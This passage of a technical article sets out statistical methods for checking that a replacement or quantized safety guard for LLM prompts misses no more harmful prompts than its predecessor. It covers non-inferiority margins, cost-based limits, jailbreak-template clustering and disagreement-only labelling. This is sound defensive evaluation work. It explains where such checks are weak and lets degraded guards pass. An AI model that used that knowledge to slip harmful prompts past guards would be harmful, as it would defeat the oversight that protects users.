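Their example is cabotegravir, a long-acting drug that prevents HIV infection. Among women in sub-Saharan Africa it prevents an estimated 92.8% of infections, with a 95% interval of 76.1% to 97.8%. The infection rate is therefore 0.072 times the rate without the drug, and ln 0.072 ≈ −2.63. Half of this effect is about −1.32, which corresponds to preventing 73.2% of infections. A new drug has to prevent at least that share.

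This calculation depends on the constancy assumption, that the old treatment works as well in the new trial as it did in the earlier ones. This assumption can fail if, for example, patients take the drug less reliably or other care has improved. There are two main ways to handle the uncertainty in the earlier estimate. Let *E* be the size of the old treatment's estimated effect on the log scale, *d* the observed log ratio of infection rates (new drug to old), and *s*₁ and *s*₂ the standard errors of *E* and *d*.

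- The fixed-margin method takes the weakest effect in the earlier 95% interval as M1. The new drug passes if *d* + 1.96*s*₂ < ½(*E* − 1.96*s*₁).
- The synthesis method combines the two sources of error. The new drug passes if *d* + 1.96√(*s*₂² + ¼*s*₁²) < ½*E*.

For cabotegravir, *E* is 2.63 and the interval implies an *s*₁ of about 0.61. In a new trial with an *s*₂ of 0.3, the fixed-margin method would pass a drug with an observed infection rate up to 14% higher than cabotegravir's, and the synthesis method would pass one up to 61% higher. Olivas-Martinez and colleagues explain that the traditional synthesis method controls the risk of wrongly approving a drug only if constancy holds. The fixed-margin method tolerates some departure from constancy because it starts from a pessimistic estimate.

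For a guard, the equivalent of a placebo is no guard, which misses every harmful prompt. An operator can therefore measure the predecessor's whole effect in the same test as the successor's, without relying on earlier data. The constancy problem returns if the operator takes the predecessor's miss rate from an old report, because attackers change their methods. A predecessor that missed 8.8% of harmful prompts at launch may miss 20% today, and a successor nearly as good as today's predecessor would then miss far more than the reported 8.8%.

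In the example, the predecessor reduces the miss rate from 100% to 8.8%, an effect of 91.2 points. A successor that preserved half of this effect could miss 54.4% of harmful prompts. An operator would get the same miss rate by running the predecessor on every second prompt. Halving the effect on the log scale, as in the HIV example, gives a miss rate of √0.088 ≈ 29.7%.

Olivas-Martinez and colleagues worry that the 50% rule is too strict when the old treatment is highly effective. They suggest requiring only a minimum effect over placebo, such as preventing 30% of infections. For a guard, that would permit a miss rate of 70%. This can make sense in medicine, because a weaker drug that is cheaper or easier to take may protect people who would not have used the stronger one. A new guard normally replaces the old one for everybody, so no such group would benefit.

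### What the rules would permit

The table applies each rule to the 4,000 harmful prompts in the example. The rates are upper limits, and the successor's observed rate would have to be somewhat lower because of sampling error.

| Rule | Limit on the miss rate | Misses in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor, for comparison | 8.8% | 352 |
| At most 1 percentage point worse | 9.8% | 392 |
| Miss rate at most 1.25 times the predecessor's | 11.0% | 440 |
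| Catch rate at least 80% of the predecessor's | 27.0% | 1,082 |
| Half the effect preserved, log scale | 29.7% | 1,187 |
| Half the effect preserved, ordinary scale | 54.4% | 2,176 |

The 80 to 125% rule would let the successor miss up to 11.0% of harmful prompts if the operator applies it to misses, and up to 27.0% if the operator applies it to catches. Drug makers do not face this choice, because a blood concentration has no complement as a miss rate does. A ratio limit on misses also permits a larger increase in the miss rate when the predecessor is worse. If the predecessor missed 40% of harmful prompts, the successor could miss 50%.

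The one-point margin is the strictest in the table, but it still permits about 11% more misses. For false alarms, the same margin would let the rate double from 1% to 2%. If the classifier sees a million harmless prompts a day, it would wrongly block 10,000 more of them each day.

Operators can copy the regulators' procedure of fixing a margin in advance, basing it on a judgment about harm, and applying it to the whole confidence interval. They should not copy the numbers, which are unrelated to the harm caused by a missed prompt. The 20% behind the bioequivalence limits is a judgment about drug exposure, and the 50% rule was designed for treatments that may have other advantages.

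### How "recovery" percentages hide misses

Developers of quantized models often report accuracy as a percentage of the original model's accuracy. Red Hat (2025), a software company, states that all the quantized models in its public collection recover more than 99% of their baseline accuracy, which works like a relative margin of 1%.

Red Hat also publishes quantized versions of Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter guard. Their model cards compare each version with the original on 39 test sets, listing recall (the share of harmful inputs caught) and "recovery" (the new recall as a percentage of the old). *Llama-Guard-4-12B-quantized.w8a8* covers an 8-bit version, and *Llama-Guard-4-12B-quantized.w4a16* covers a 4-bit version. The last two columns below are calculated from the recalls.

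| Test set and version | Recall | Recovery | Miss rate | Increase in misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AART, 8-bit | 0.776 → 0.769 | 99.1% | 22.4% → 23.1% | 3% |
| HarmBench, 8-bit | 0.922 → 0.912 | 98.9% | 7.8% → 8.8% | 13% |
| HEx-PHI, 4-bit | 0.933 → 0.913 | 97.9% | 6.7% → 8.7% | 30% |
| HarmfulQA, 4-bit | 0.231 → 0.210 | 90.9% | 76.9% → 79.0% | 3% |

The recovery for HarmBench is almost the same as for AART, but the increase in misses is four times as large. The relation between the two measures is

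increase in misses = (1 − recovery) × recall / (1 − recall).

A recovery target, which sets the share of its predecessor's recall that the replacement must keep, is least protective when the predecessor's recall is high. A recovery of 99% means 1% more misses if the predecessor's recall was 50%, but almost twice as many if it was 99%, because the miss rate rises from 1% to 1.99%.

The relative increase in misses can make equally dangerous losses look very different. The 4-bit version loses about two percentage points on both HEx-PHI and HarmfulQA, letting through about 20 more harmful prompts per thousand. That is a 30% increase in misses on one dataset and only 3% on the other, but the two losses are equally dangerous if the prompts are. The difference in percentage points is a better basis for a margin because multiplying it by the volume of harmful traffic gives the number of additional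 misses.

A relative limit is still useful as a second safeguard because test prompts may be harder than real ones. If the predecessor misses 8.8% of the test set but only 1% of harmful traffic, an increase of one percentage point is small relative to the test miss rate but would double the miss rate in production. The operator can also require, for instance, that the miss rate rise by no more than 10% of the predecessor's rate.

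Averaging recoveries also distorts the comparison. Red Hat's *Llama-Guard-4-12B-FP8-dynamic*, the model card for a version in an 8-bit floating-point format, reports an average recall recovery of 100.9%, which suggests a slight improvement. Nearly a third of the gain comes from one test set, ConvAbuse, where recall rose from 0.148 to 0.164 (110.8% recovery). On a set of malicious instructions, recall fell from 0.70 to 0.68. Whether a version meets a target can also depend on the measure. The 4-bit version's average recovery is 99.1% for F1 but 98.5% for recall, so it would meet a 99% target only if the target were set on F1.

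The cards give no confidence intervals, and some of the differences come from very few prompts. The HEx-PHI recalls are consistent with a set of 300 prompts, in which case misses rose from 20 to 26. A difference of six prompts is too small to establish whether the real increase is closer to 5% or 50%.

Red Hat's own demonstration of quantization has the same problem. A chat model's score on school mathematics questions fell from 67.10% to 66.72%, which is 99.43% recovery, but each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the two runs were independent, the 90% interval for recovery would be roughly 95% to 104%. A paired analysis would probably narrow this range because both runs used the same questions, but the two scores alone cannot show that recovery exceeds 99%.

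### A margin based on costs and traffic

An operator can calculate a margin from the cost of an error and the number of times it could occur. Suppose the service receives *H* harmful and *B* harmless prompts a day. If the successor is worse by exactly the margins δₘ for misses and δ_f for false alarms, it will cause *H*δₘ more misses and *B*δ_f more false alarms each day. Let *c*ₘ and *c*_f be the average costs of a miss and a false alarm, and *L*ₘ and *L*_f the daily losses that the operator is prepared to accept from each. Then

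δₘ = *L*ₘ / (*H* × *c*ₘ) and δ_f = *L*_f / (*B* × *c*_f).

The average loss from a miss is smaller than the loss in the worst case, because the chat model may still refuse the request or the user may do nothing with the answer. The average must include harm to people outside the company. Otherwise the operator could justify a wide margin by counting its own savings and ignoring other people's losses.

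Suppose the service in the example receives a million harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts a day. The operator values a miss at $20 and a false alarm at 5 cents. The successor saves $300 a day in computing, and the operator will accept expected losses of up to $100 a day from each type of error. The margins are then

- δₘ = 100 / (1,000 × 20) = 0.5 percentage points, or five more misses a day;
- δ_f = 100 / (1,000,000 × 0.05) = 0.2 percentage points, or 2,000 more false alarms a day.

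The successor's observed increases were 0.4 points for misses and 0.1 for false alarms. Both are below these margins, but the increase in misses leaves little room for sampling error.

The $20 is the weakest part of this calculation. If a miss costs $200, the margin for misses shrinks to 0.05 points. But every margin implies a cost per miss, and the formula can be solved for it. An operator that accepts losses of $100 a day and chooses a one-point margin is assuming that a miss costs no more than $10. People who disagree can dispute the $10, which is easier than arguing about whether one point is "small".

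The two margins should stay separate. Under a single limit on total cost, the $200 saved by 4,000 fewer false alarms a day could offset the cost of ten more misses.

Average harm is also a poor guide to rare catastrophes. For requests about dangerous pathogens, the operator may prefer to limit the number of additional misses directly. If the service receives five such requests a day and the operator will accept one more miss a year, the margin is 1/1,825, or about 0.055 percentage points. The operator may be unable to collect enough test prompts to confirm that the difference is this small. This does not justify a wider margin, because the harm from a miss does not depend on the size of the test. The operator could instead keep running the predecessor alongside the successor for that category.

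Any of these margins applies to a single replacement, and losses can accumulate if the operator allows the same amount each time.

### How one developer justified its margin

Developers of classifiers rarely publish a margin, let alone a reason for it. An exception is *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, 2026). The study tests whether DETECT-3B-Omni, Resemble AI's detector of AI-generated speech, is equally accurate for different groups of recordings, such as harmless and fraudulent messages or male and female speakers. Two groups count as equivalent if the 99% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lies within ±2 percentage points. The study compares groups of recordings rather than two versions of the detector, but the method is the same.

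The detector was correct on 98.3% of 10,240 recordings, and all seven comparisons passed. Müller and colleagues defend the ±2-point margin by pointing out that it is tighter than those of three large clinical trials, which used 3.5, 8 and 12 points. They also argue that it is close to the level of sampling noise. When they randomly split sets of 2,560 recordings in half, two of the four intervals extended beyond ±2 points, even though the halves differed only by chance.

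Neither argument is about how much harm a difference would do. The trials measured outcomes such as repeat treatment for pneumonia and suppression of HIV, and their margins depend on how common and how serious those outcomes are. An 8-point margin for repeat antibiotics is no guide to how many more fake calls a bank can tolerate. Noise also depends on sample size, so with half as many recordings the intervals would have been wider and the noise argument would have supported a looser margin. The random splits show that 1,280 recordings per group are too few to test a two-point margin reliably. The splits also come from the study's own data, so they cannot have been a reason for choosing the margin beforehand.

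The margin is larger than the detector's overall error rate of 1.7%. The detector was wrong on 1.3% of recordings from speakers in the eastern United States and 2.3% of recordings from speakers in the west. The western rate is about 77% higher, and the confidence interval for the difference, 0.3 to 1.7 points, excludes zero, but the two groups still count as equivalent under this margin. The error rate was 2.1% for men and 1.3% for women, and the interval for that difference also excludes zero. Müller and colleagues call these differences negligible. They may be, but that depends on the number of calls and the consequences of an error, which they do not discuss.

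Using one margin for all errors makes the problem worse. The detector wrongly flagged about 3% of real recordings but missed only about 0.45% of fakes. A margin of two percentage points might be defensible for false alarms, but it is more than four times the rate of missed fakes. A quarter of that rate would be about 0.1 points. In the comparison between fake recordings with harmless content and those with fraudulent content, the interval extended about 0.5 points to either side, so a test with the narrower margin would have needed at least 25 times as many recordings.

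## Choosing test inputs and paying for labels

To test a margin of half a percentage point on the miss rate, an operator needs thousands of harmful prompts with reliable labels. Live traffic contains few such prompts. Public benchmarks contain many, but their mix of harms does not match that of any particular service.

### Traffic and curated sets

The service in the example receives a million harmless prompts and 1,000 harmful ones a day. Labellers would have to read about four million randomly sampled prompts to find 4,000 harmful ones.

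Curated sets avoid this expense. The operator can gather harmful prompts from benchmarks, past incidents and red-teamers, who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. But the pooled miss rate then depends on how many prompts of each kind the compilers happened to include. Suppose that half of the 4,000 harmful prompts in the example concern fraud and half concern weapons, and that the successor misses 40 more of the fraud prompts and 24 fewer of the weapons prompts. The pooled increase is 16 prompts, or 0.4 points. If fraud makes up 90% of the service's harmful traffic, the increase in production is

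0.9 × 2.0 − 0.1 × 1.2 ≈ 1.7 percentage points,

more than three times the 0.5-point margin from the cost calculation.

The operator can reweight any curated set this way after estimating from traffic how common each category is. Reweighting does not help if the fraud prompts in the set are unlike real ones. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns of a similar problem, spectrum bias. A study that includes only very healthy and severely ill people makes a diagnostic test look too accurate, because it leaves out the difficult cases in between. A benchmark of blatant requests likewise makes a guard look too accurate. It can also hide differences between two guards, because quantization mostly changes verdicts close to the threshold.

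### Sampling traffic by risk

Another option is to oversample the risky part of the traffic and correct for it afterwards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating its policies. Existing safety models give each item a risk score *s*. Pinterest draws items with probability *p*, proportional to the number of views times (*s* + ε), and weights each sampled item by 1/*p*, so an item that was twice as likely to be drawn counts half as much. The small constant ε gives items with very low scores a chance of being drawn, since some of them are harmful content the safety models missed.

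For two guards, the reweighted change in the miss rate is

*d* = (weighted new misses − weighted new catches) / weighted harmful prompts.

Reweighting removes bias but can leave an estimate very noisy. If the example's error rates hold in traffic, the predecessor flags 10,912 prompts a day, of which 912 are harmful, and passes 990,088, of which 88 are harmful. If the operator labels 5,000 prompts from each group, the flagged sample contains about 418 harmful prompts, each representing about 2.2 in the day's traffic. The passed sample usually contains no harmful prompts or just one, which would represent 198. The estimate of the predecessor's miss rate is then 0% or about 18%, when the true rate is 8.8%.

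Dobi and colleagues monitor this problem with the effective sample size, (Σ*a*)² / Σ*a*², where *a* is an item's weight. If the second sample contains one harmful prompt, the 419 harmful prompts are equivalent to only about 30 equally weighted ones. Dobi and colleagues recommend running a pilot for a few days, then making selection depend on the risk score only as strongly as needed to find enough violations. An operator comparing guards should take the score from a third model, because a harmful prompt that both guards confidently pass would have little chance of selection if either guard supplied the score.

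### Near-duplicate prompts

Collections of attacks often contain many prompts made from one template, and a guard tends to treat them alike. A hundred versions of one jailbreak therefore provide less information than a hundred different jailbreaks. For *n* prompts in families of equal size *m*,

effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

The denominator is called the design effect. The intraclass correlation, *r*, is the share of total variance that comes from differences between families. It is about 0 if versions of a template behave like unrelated prompts and 1 if they always give the same result. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that confidence intervals widen by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect. If the 4,000 harmful prompts came from 400 templates with ten versions each, and *r*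 were 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7. The prompts would then provide as much information as 1,081 independent ones, and the intervals would be 1.9 times as wide.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports a check of this kind on its 200 harmful queries. A comparison of overlapping eight-character strings found 38 near-copies, all from one source. That leaves 162 distinct queries, so intervals that treat all 200 as independent are too narrow by a factor of √(200/162) ≈ 1.11. The check misses paraphrases that share little wording, so there may be fewer than 162 distinct queries.

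Duplicates are especially misleading when a test finds no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that with 299 independent prompts, a model with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of being wrongly certified (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). If those 299 prompts were really 30 prompts in about ten near-identical versions each, the model would pass about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰).

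In a comparison of two guards, the clustering that matters is that of the changed verdicts. Let *d*ᵢ be 1 for a new miss, −1 for a new catch and 0 when the guards agree, and let *d̄* be the average. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error for clustered questions, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) discusses the version for a difference between two models. It amounts to

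SE = (1/*n*) × √[ Σ over families of (Σ within the family of (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*))² ].

In the example, the standard error is 0.32 points if all prompts are independent. It rises to 0.89 points if the changed verdicts come in families of eight that all change together (11 families of new misses and nine of new catches). An operator with a limited budget should therefore collect more templates before collecting more versions of each.

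### Labels must not come from the predecessor

Scoring a successor against its predecessor's verdicts makes it look too accurate. If the successor was distilled from the predecessor, it also gets credit for copying the predecessor's errors. The FDA recommends comparing a new diagnostic test with a reference standard, the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. When a maker can compare the new test only with an older, imperfect one, the FDA asks the maker to call the result "positive percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity".

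A predecessor's judgments can also enter the labels indirectly. *Protect* (2025) describes a guard whose developers had a teacher model relabel their data, which changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly by removing false positives. Relabelling may well improve training data, but a predecessor that relabelled a test set this way would be scored against its own judgments on about a fifth of the items. Islam and colleagues limit inherited errors during training by distilling fully only where the teacher agrees with an independent label. This improves the student, but the test still needs labels that the teacher did not influence.

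In their distillation study, da Cruz Filho and colleagues kept the training labels separate from the test labels. Llama Guard 3 8B assigned each of roughly 97,000 training prompts from 24 public datasets to one of seven harm categories or to none. It did not label the 6,361 test prompts. Of these, 5,761 are harmful prompts from published benchmarks, whose categories the researchers mapped onto the seven. The other 600 are harmless prompts that the researchers set aside before training, favouring ones that look like violations. When a prompt appeared in both the training and test data, they deleted the training copy.

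Da Cruz Filho and colleagues also corrected the training labels for two kinds of error the teacher was known to make. For example, the teacher had marked some prompts from two attack collections as safe, although everything in those collections is harmful. The researchers took categories for about 150 of these prompts from a backup guard and the original dataset labels, and dropped another 90.

The table gives results for the teacher and two students, with 95% intervals. The miss-rate intervals are calculated from the published counts, assuming the prompts are independent.

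| | Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | Qwen2.5-0.5B (student) | DistilBERT (student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, 1,176 standard prompts | 0.556 (0.524–0.586) | 0.503 (0.472–0.535) | 0.500 (0.468–0.529) |
| Macro-F1, 3,000 adversarial prompts | 0.588 (0.566–0.610) | 0.568 (0.545–0.590) | 0.618 (0.594–0.641) |
| Miss rate, 5,761 harmful prompts | 26.4% (25.2–27.5) | 29.2% (28.0–30.4) | 22.9% (21.8–24.0) |
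| False-alarm rate, 600 harmless prompts | 4.8% (3.2–6.5) | 3.8% (2.3–5.3) | 10.3% (8.0–12.8) |

The intervals for the teacher and the Qwen student overlap on the standard prompts, but that does not show equivalence either. Even if the two scores came from independent samples, the 95% interval for the loss in score would run from about 0.01 to 0.10.

The false-alarm totals, 23 for the Qwen student and 29 for the teacher, do not show how many of the wrongly flagged prompts were the same. The upper 95% bound on the change in the false-alarm rate is a fall of 0.3 points if all 23 were among the teacher's 29, and a rise of 1.0 point if none were. A paired table would show the overlap. In either case, 600 prompts are too few for the 0.2-point margin in the earlier cost calculation, which corresponds to about one prompt.

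More than half of the harmful prompts that Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used come from one benchmark, ALERT, so their pooled miss rate mostly reflects performance on ALERT. They did not check their category mapping against human judgment. They also measured speed on an 8-bit version of the Qwen student, which scored 0.467 on the standard prompts rather than the 0.503 in the table. An operator should test the exact version it will deploy.

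### Why only disagreements need labels

Independent labels are expensive, but a comparison needs fewer of them than a measurement of either guard alone. For each prompt, let *D* be the successor's error minus the predecessor's, where an error counts as 1 and a correct verdict as 0. If the guards give the same verdict, both are right or both are wrong, so *D* is 0 whatever the true label. Let *A* be 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. The change in the overall error rate is then

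Δ = E[*D*] = E[*D* × *A*], so |Δ| ≤ ρ,

where ρ is the disagreement rate. The operator can measure ρ without any labels.

At the example's rates, the guards disagree on 40 harmful and 6,000 harmless prompts a day. The operator can label only those 6,040 prompts, not the other 995,000, and learn that the successor adds 22 misses and removes 18. This is enough to check a margin stated as a count, such as five extra misses a day. For a margin in percentage points, the operator also needs the total number of harmful prompts, including those that both guards pass.

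Makers of diagnostic tests have often overlooked that total. In a practice called discrepant resolution, they retest only the samples on which two tests disagree, assume the agreements are correct, and calculate sensitivity from the revised table. The FDA rejects this practice because two tests can agree and both be wrong. It recommends applying the reference standard to all disagreements and a random sample of agreements. For a guard, that sample should again favour risky prompts, since very few of the prompts that both guards pass are harmful.

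Another compromise is to label everything that at least one guard flags. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* had a reference standard only for patients with at least one positive test, so it analysed ratios of true-positive rates. In the example the ratio is 3,632/3,648 = 99.6%, which is the same "recovery" that Red Hat reports and has the same weakness. With this ratio, the successor could have 5% more misses than its predecessor if the two guards share 280 misses, or 22% more (88 against 72) if they share none. The screening study could also estimate absolute accuracy because it used three tests, and disease was very unlikely in patients who were negative on all three. An operator cannot assume that harm is equally unlikely in prompts that every guard passes, because attackers look for harmful prompts that do so.

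Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad of Medtronic evaluated the company's updated model for detecting atrial fibrillation in heart recordings in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* (2023). The old and new models disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts labelled only those. To make up for the missing labels, they assumed that the old model's accuracy and the share of true cases were the same as in an earlier study. They estimated the new model's specificity (the share of healthy recordings it passes) at 87.5%, with a 95% interval of 83.9% to 92.0%. Full labelling of 1,372 recordings from other patients gave 88.9%.

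The match is less reassuring than it looks. The old model's specificity was 81.4% on the second set, but Musgrove and colleagues had assumed 72.7%. The update therefore improved specificity by 7.5 points in one analysis and 14.8 in the other. Differences between the patients may explain part of this gap, but relying on an old estimate of accuracy also brings back the constancy problem.

### DISCERN and its zero-label certificate

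*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) turns the identity into a procedure called DISCERN. The operator runs both models on live traffic and chooses a tolerance ε for the rise in average loss. If the largest possible loss on one input is *B*, the average loss cannot rise by more than *B*ρ. DISCERN maintains an upper confidence bound on ρ and certifies the update without labels as soon as *B* times that bound falls below ε. The bound is anytime-valid, so the operator can check it continuously.

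If the models disagree too often for this, DISCERN labels a random selection of the disagreements. Each labeled disagreement counts 1/*q* times, where *q* is the probability that it was selected. Another model may set *q*, for example to concentrate on suspicious cases. A poor choice of *q* requires more labels but doesn't invalidate the result. However, the decision to label must not depend on the outcome. If the operator labels a prompt because a user complained about the verdict, the estimate is biased.

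For ordinary errors, *D* is nonzero on at most the share ρ of inputs on which the models disagree, so its variance is at most ρ. To estimate its average to within ε, the operator needs on the order of ρ/ε² inputs. Uniform labelling requires labels for all of them, while DISCERN requires labels only for those on which the models disagree, or about ρ²/ε². Balachandran proves that no method with the same guarantee can improve on this rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors. If the models disagree on 4% of inputs, DISCERN needs, in theory, about 1/25 as many labels as uniform labelling.

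The experiments used 785 pairs of old and updated models. Most were simple classifiers of text, documents or images, and 70 were fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the main set of 4,290 simulated audits, the 95% interval excluded the true difference only once. DISCERN detected 651 of the 660 updates that raised the error rate by at least two percentage points, usually within about 1,000 inputs, and never flagged a harmless update.

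With a tolerance of one point, 56% of the 1,672 acceptable updates passed without labels. Acceptable updates with more than 1% disagreement needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for uniform labelling. At this tolerance, the number of labels grew in proportion to ρ, not ρ², because a lower-order term in the bound still dominated.

None of these tasks was safety classification. The guarantee also assumes that inputs are independent draws from a stable population, that labels are correct and that the loss depends only on the verdict. In a simulation with sudden bursts of different traffic, the interval excluded the true running average in 15.9% of audits. Restarting the interval every 2,000 inputs reduced failures to 6.5% of windows. Balachandran offers an extension for losses that depend smoothly on scores, but none for open-ended text that a judge must rate.

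### When harm is rare

Overall error is a poor measure of a guard because most errors are false alarms. In the example, the predecessor makes 88 misses and 10,000 false alarms a day. A successor that flagged nothing would make only 1,000 errors, all of them misses. It would disagree with the predecessor on 1.1% of traffic, so DISCERN with a two-point tolerance would certify it without any labels. With labels, DISCERN would show that the successor makes fewer errors than the predecessor.

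The miss rate needs its own bound. Let π be the share of traffic that is harmful. The miss rate can change only through prompts that are harmful and on which the guards disagree, and these make up at most a share ρ of all traffic. Dividing by the share of harmful prompts gives

|change in miss rate| ≤ ρ/π.

DISCERN gives the same bound if a miss has a loss of 1/π and a false alarm has a loss of zero, which makes *B* equal to 1/π. With the earlier figures of π = 0.1% and ρ = 0.05%, the bound is 50%. In the example, ρ is 0.6%, so the bound is about 600% and excludes nothing.

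To certify a 0.5-point margin on misses without labels, the operator would have to show that ρ is below five in a million, which requires about 600,000 prompts with no disagreements. A port that reproduces every score exactly could pass, but one with the rounding noise assumed earlier would fail, because that noise changes 0.2% of verdicts, 400 times the limit. False alarms are much easier to bound. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so dividing ρ by 1 − π hardly changes it.

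Labelling the disagreements is an inefficient way to test the miss rate. One day's 6,040 disagreements include about 40 harmful prompts, so the net change in misses has a standard error of √40 ≈ 6, which is more than the margin of five. After 30 days and some 180,000 labels, an observed increase of four misses a day would have an upper 95% bound of about 5.9, still above the margin. The operator therefore needs a sample enriched with harmful prompts to test the miss rate. Disagreements in live traffic remain useful for checking false alarms and for finding kinds of misses that the enriched sample lacks.

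The bound also depends on a correct value of π. Dobi and colleagues show that if 0.1% of content is harmful and labellers wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless content as harmful, about half of the apparent harm is false. The operator would then estimate π at nearly 0.2% and report a bound half as large as it should be. The standard correction is

π = (measured share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*),

where *f* is the labellers' false-alarm rate and *s* is the share of harmful items they recognise.

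### Errors in the labels

Disagreements are often ambiguous prompts close to both guards' thresholds, so labellers are likely to make more mistakes on them than on ordinary traffic. When two guards disagree on a yes-or-no verdict, exactly one is right, and a wrong label credits the other. If labellers are wrong on a share *e* of disagreements, and equally often whichever guard is right, the expected measured difference in overall error shrinks from its true value Δ to (1 − 2*e*)Δ. With 20% wrong labels, a true increase of 1.0 percentage point is measured as 0.6 on average. Labelling errors therefore make it easier for a worse successor to pass a non-inferiority test.

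Labelling errors can distort the comparison of misses even more. Of the 6,000 harmless disagreements a day in the example, the predecessor alone flagged 2,500 and the successor alone flagged 3,500. If labellers wrongly call 2% of each group harmful, they add 50 false new misses to the 22 real ones and 70 false new catches to the 18 real ones. With totals of 72 new misses and 88 new catches, the successor appears to reduce misses by 16 a day, when it actually increases them by 4.

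The operator can reduce these errors by giving each disagreement to several labellers who do not know which guard flagged it. It should mix in some prompts on which the guards agree, so that labellers cannot assume every case is disputed. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* used similar blinding to evaluate a respiratory virus test. An independent laboratory retested the disputed samples without seeing the original results, and the study reported the retest results separately instead of using them to reclassify samples.

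Using another safety classifier to settle disagreements between the old and new ones is risky, since it may share errors with one of them. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of studies without a perfect reference test, notes that settling disagreements with another imperfect test gives biased estimates. To measure the labellers' error rate, the operator can have experts recheck a random sample of the disagreements rather than easy examples, which would make the labellers look too accurate.

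Some prompts will remain ambiguous even to experts because the policy does not clearly cover them. The FDA advises against discarding unclear test results and suggests calculating accuracy twice, counting them once as positive and once as negative. The operator can do the same with ambiguous prompts. If the successor passes only when these prompts count as harmless, the operator has to clarify the policy before deciding whether the successor is acceptable.

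## Running the paired test

Once the operator has a margin for each kind of error and a set of labelled prompts, the comparison takes only a few lines of arithmetic. But the outcome can depend on choices that look minor, such as whether to accept a 5% or a 2.5% risk of approving a bad successor.

### The calculation

Before running either guard, the operator writes down the margins, the error level and the number of prompts. The procedure is then:

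1. Run both guards on every harmful prompt, with the thresholds they would have in production.
2. Among the *n* prompts, count the new misses, *b*, and the new catches, *c*.
3. Calculate the change in the miss rate, *d* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and the disagreement rate, ρ = (*b* + *c*)/*n*.
4. Calculate the standard error, SE = √[(ρ − *d*²)/*n*].
5. Calculate the upper limit, *d* + *z* × SE, where *z* is 1.645 for a 5% error level and 1.96 for 2.5%.
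6. Conclude that the successor is non-inferior on misses if the upper limit is below the margin.
7. Do the same on the harmless prompts, where *b* counts new false alarms and *c* counts old ones that the successor avoids. Approve the successor only if it passes both tests.

The standard error depends on the variance of the prompts' scores, where a new miss scores 1, a new catch scores −1 and agreement between the guards scores 0. The average score is *d*. The squared score is 1 when the guards disagree and 0 when they agree, so its average is ρ. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, or ρ − *d*².

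In the example, *b* is 88, *c* is 72 and *n* is 4,000. The miss rate rises by 0.4 percentage points, and

SE = √[(0.04 − 0.004²)/4,000] ≈ 0.0032, or 0.32 points.

At the 5% level, the upper limit is 0.92 points. The successor passes with a one-point margin but fails with the 0.5-point margin from the cost calculation.

On the 20,000 harmless prompts, the successor adds 70 false alarms and avoids 50, so the false-alarm rate rises by 0.10 percentage points. The standard error is 0.055 points and the upper limit is 0.19 points, just inside the 0.2-point margin from the same cost calculation.

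Pairing greatly reduces the standard error here. If the operator had tested each guard on its own sample of 4,000 harmful prompts, the standard error would have been 0.64 points and the upper limit 1.45. But the formula assumes that prompts are independent. If the changed verdicts come in families of eight, as in the earlier calculation, the standard error is 0.89 points, the upper limit is 1.86, and the successor fails.

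The operator also has to decide in advance what counts as a verdict. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) scored one model's answers to 1,000 school mathematics questions with two standard rules for extracting the final number. Accuracy was 23.2% under one rule and 56.6% under the other, because the stricter rule rejected many correct answers that contained a dollar sign. A guard's written verdict can be misread in the same way, so the operator should parse both guards' outputs with the code that production will use.

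Sometimes a guard returns nothing, for example because it times out. Medical trials have a similar problem when a patient misses one of two assessments. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that still use the completed assessment, but they assume that a missing result is no more likely to be a failure than a recorded one. That may not hold for a guard, which probably times out more often on long prompts, and these may also be harder to classify. It is simpler to record what the service would do when the guard returns nothing, so that a harmful prompt it lets through counts as a miss.

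### Testing for equivalence

An operator who wants to show equivalence needs a lower limit as well. TOST compares the observed difference with each margin:

(0.4 − 1)/0.316 ≈ −1.90 and (0.4 + 1)/0.316 ≈ 4.43.

The corresponding *p*-values are 0.029 and less than 0.00001. Both are below 0.05, so the two guards' miss rates are equivalent within one point. The operator reports the larger *p*-value.

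The 90% interval, which leaves out 5% on each side, runs from −0.12 to 0.92 points and leads to the same conclusion. Although there are two tests, the risk of wrongly claiming equivalence is only 5%, because the true difference cannot be both above the upper margin and below the lower one.

A retrained guard whose miss rate on harmful prompts was two percentage points lower than its predecessor's would fail an equivalence test with a one-point margin, even though it had improved. Equivalence is therefore worth requiring only of a port or a quantized copy, where even a large improvement would suggest that something had gone wrong.

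### Fixing the error level in advance

At the 2.5% level, the upper limit on the change in misses is 1.02 points, so the successor fails the one-point margin it passed at 5%. The limit for false alarms rises from 0.19 to 0.21 points, also just over its 0.2-point margin. An operator who has seen these numbers can no longer choose the level impartially.

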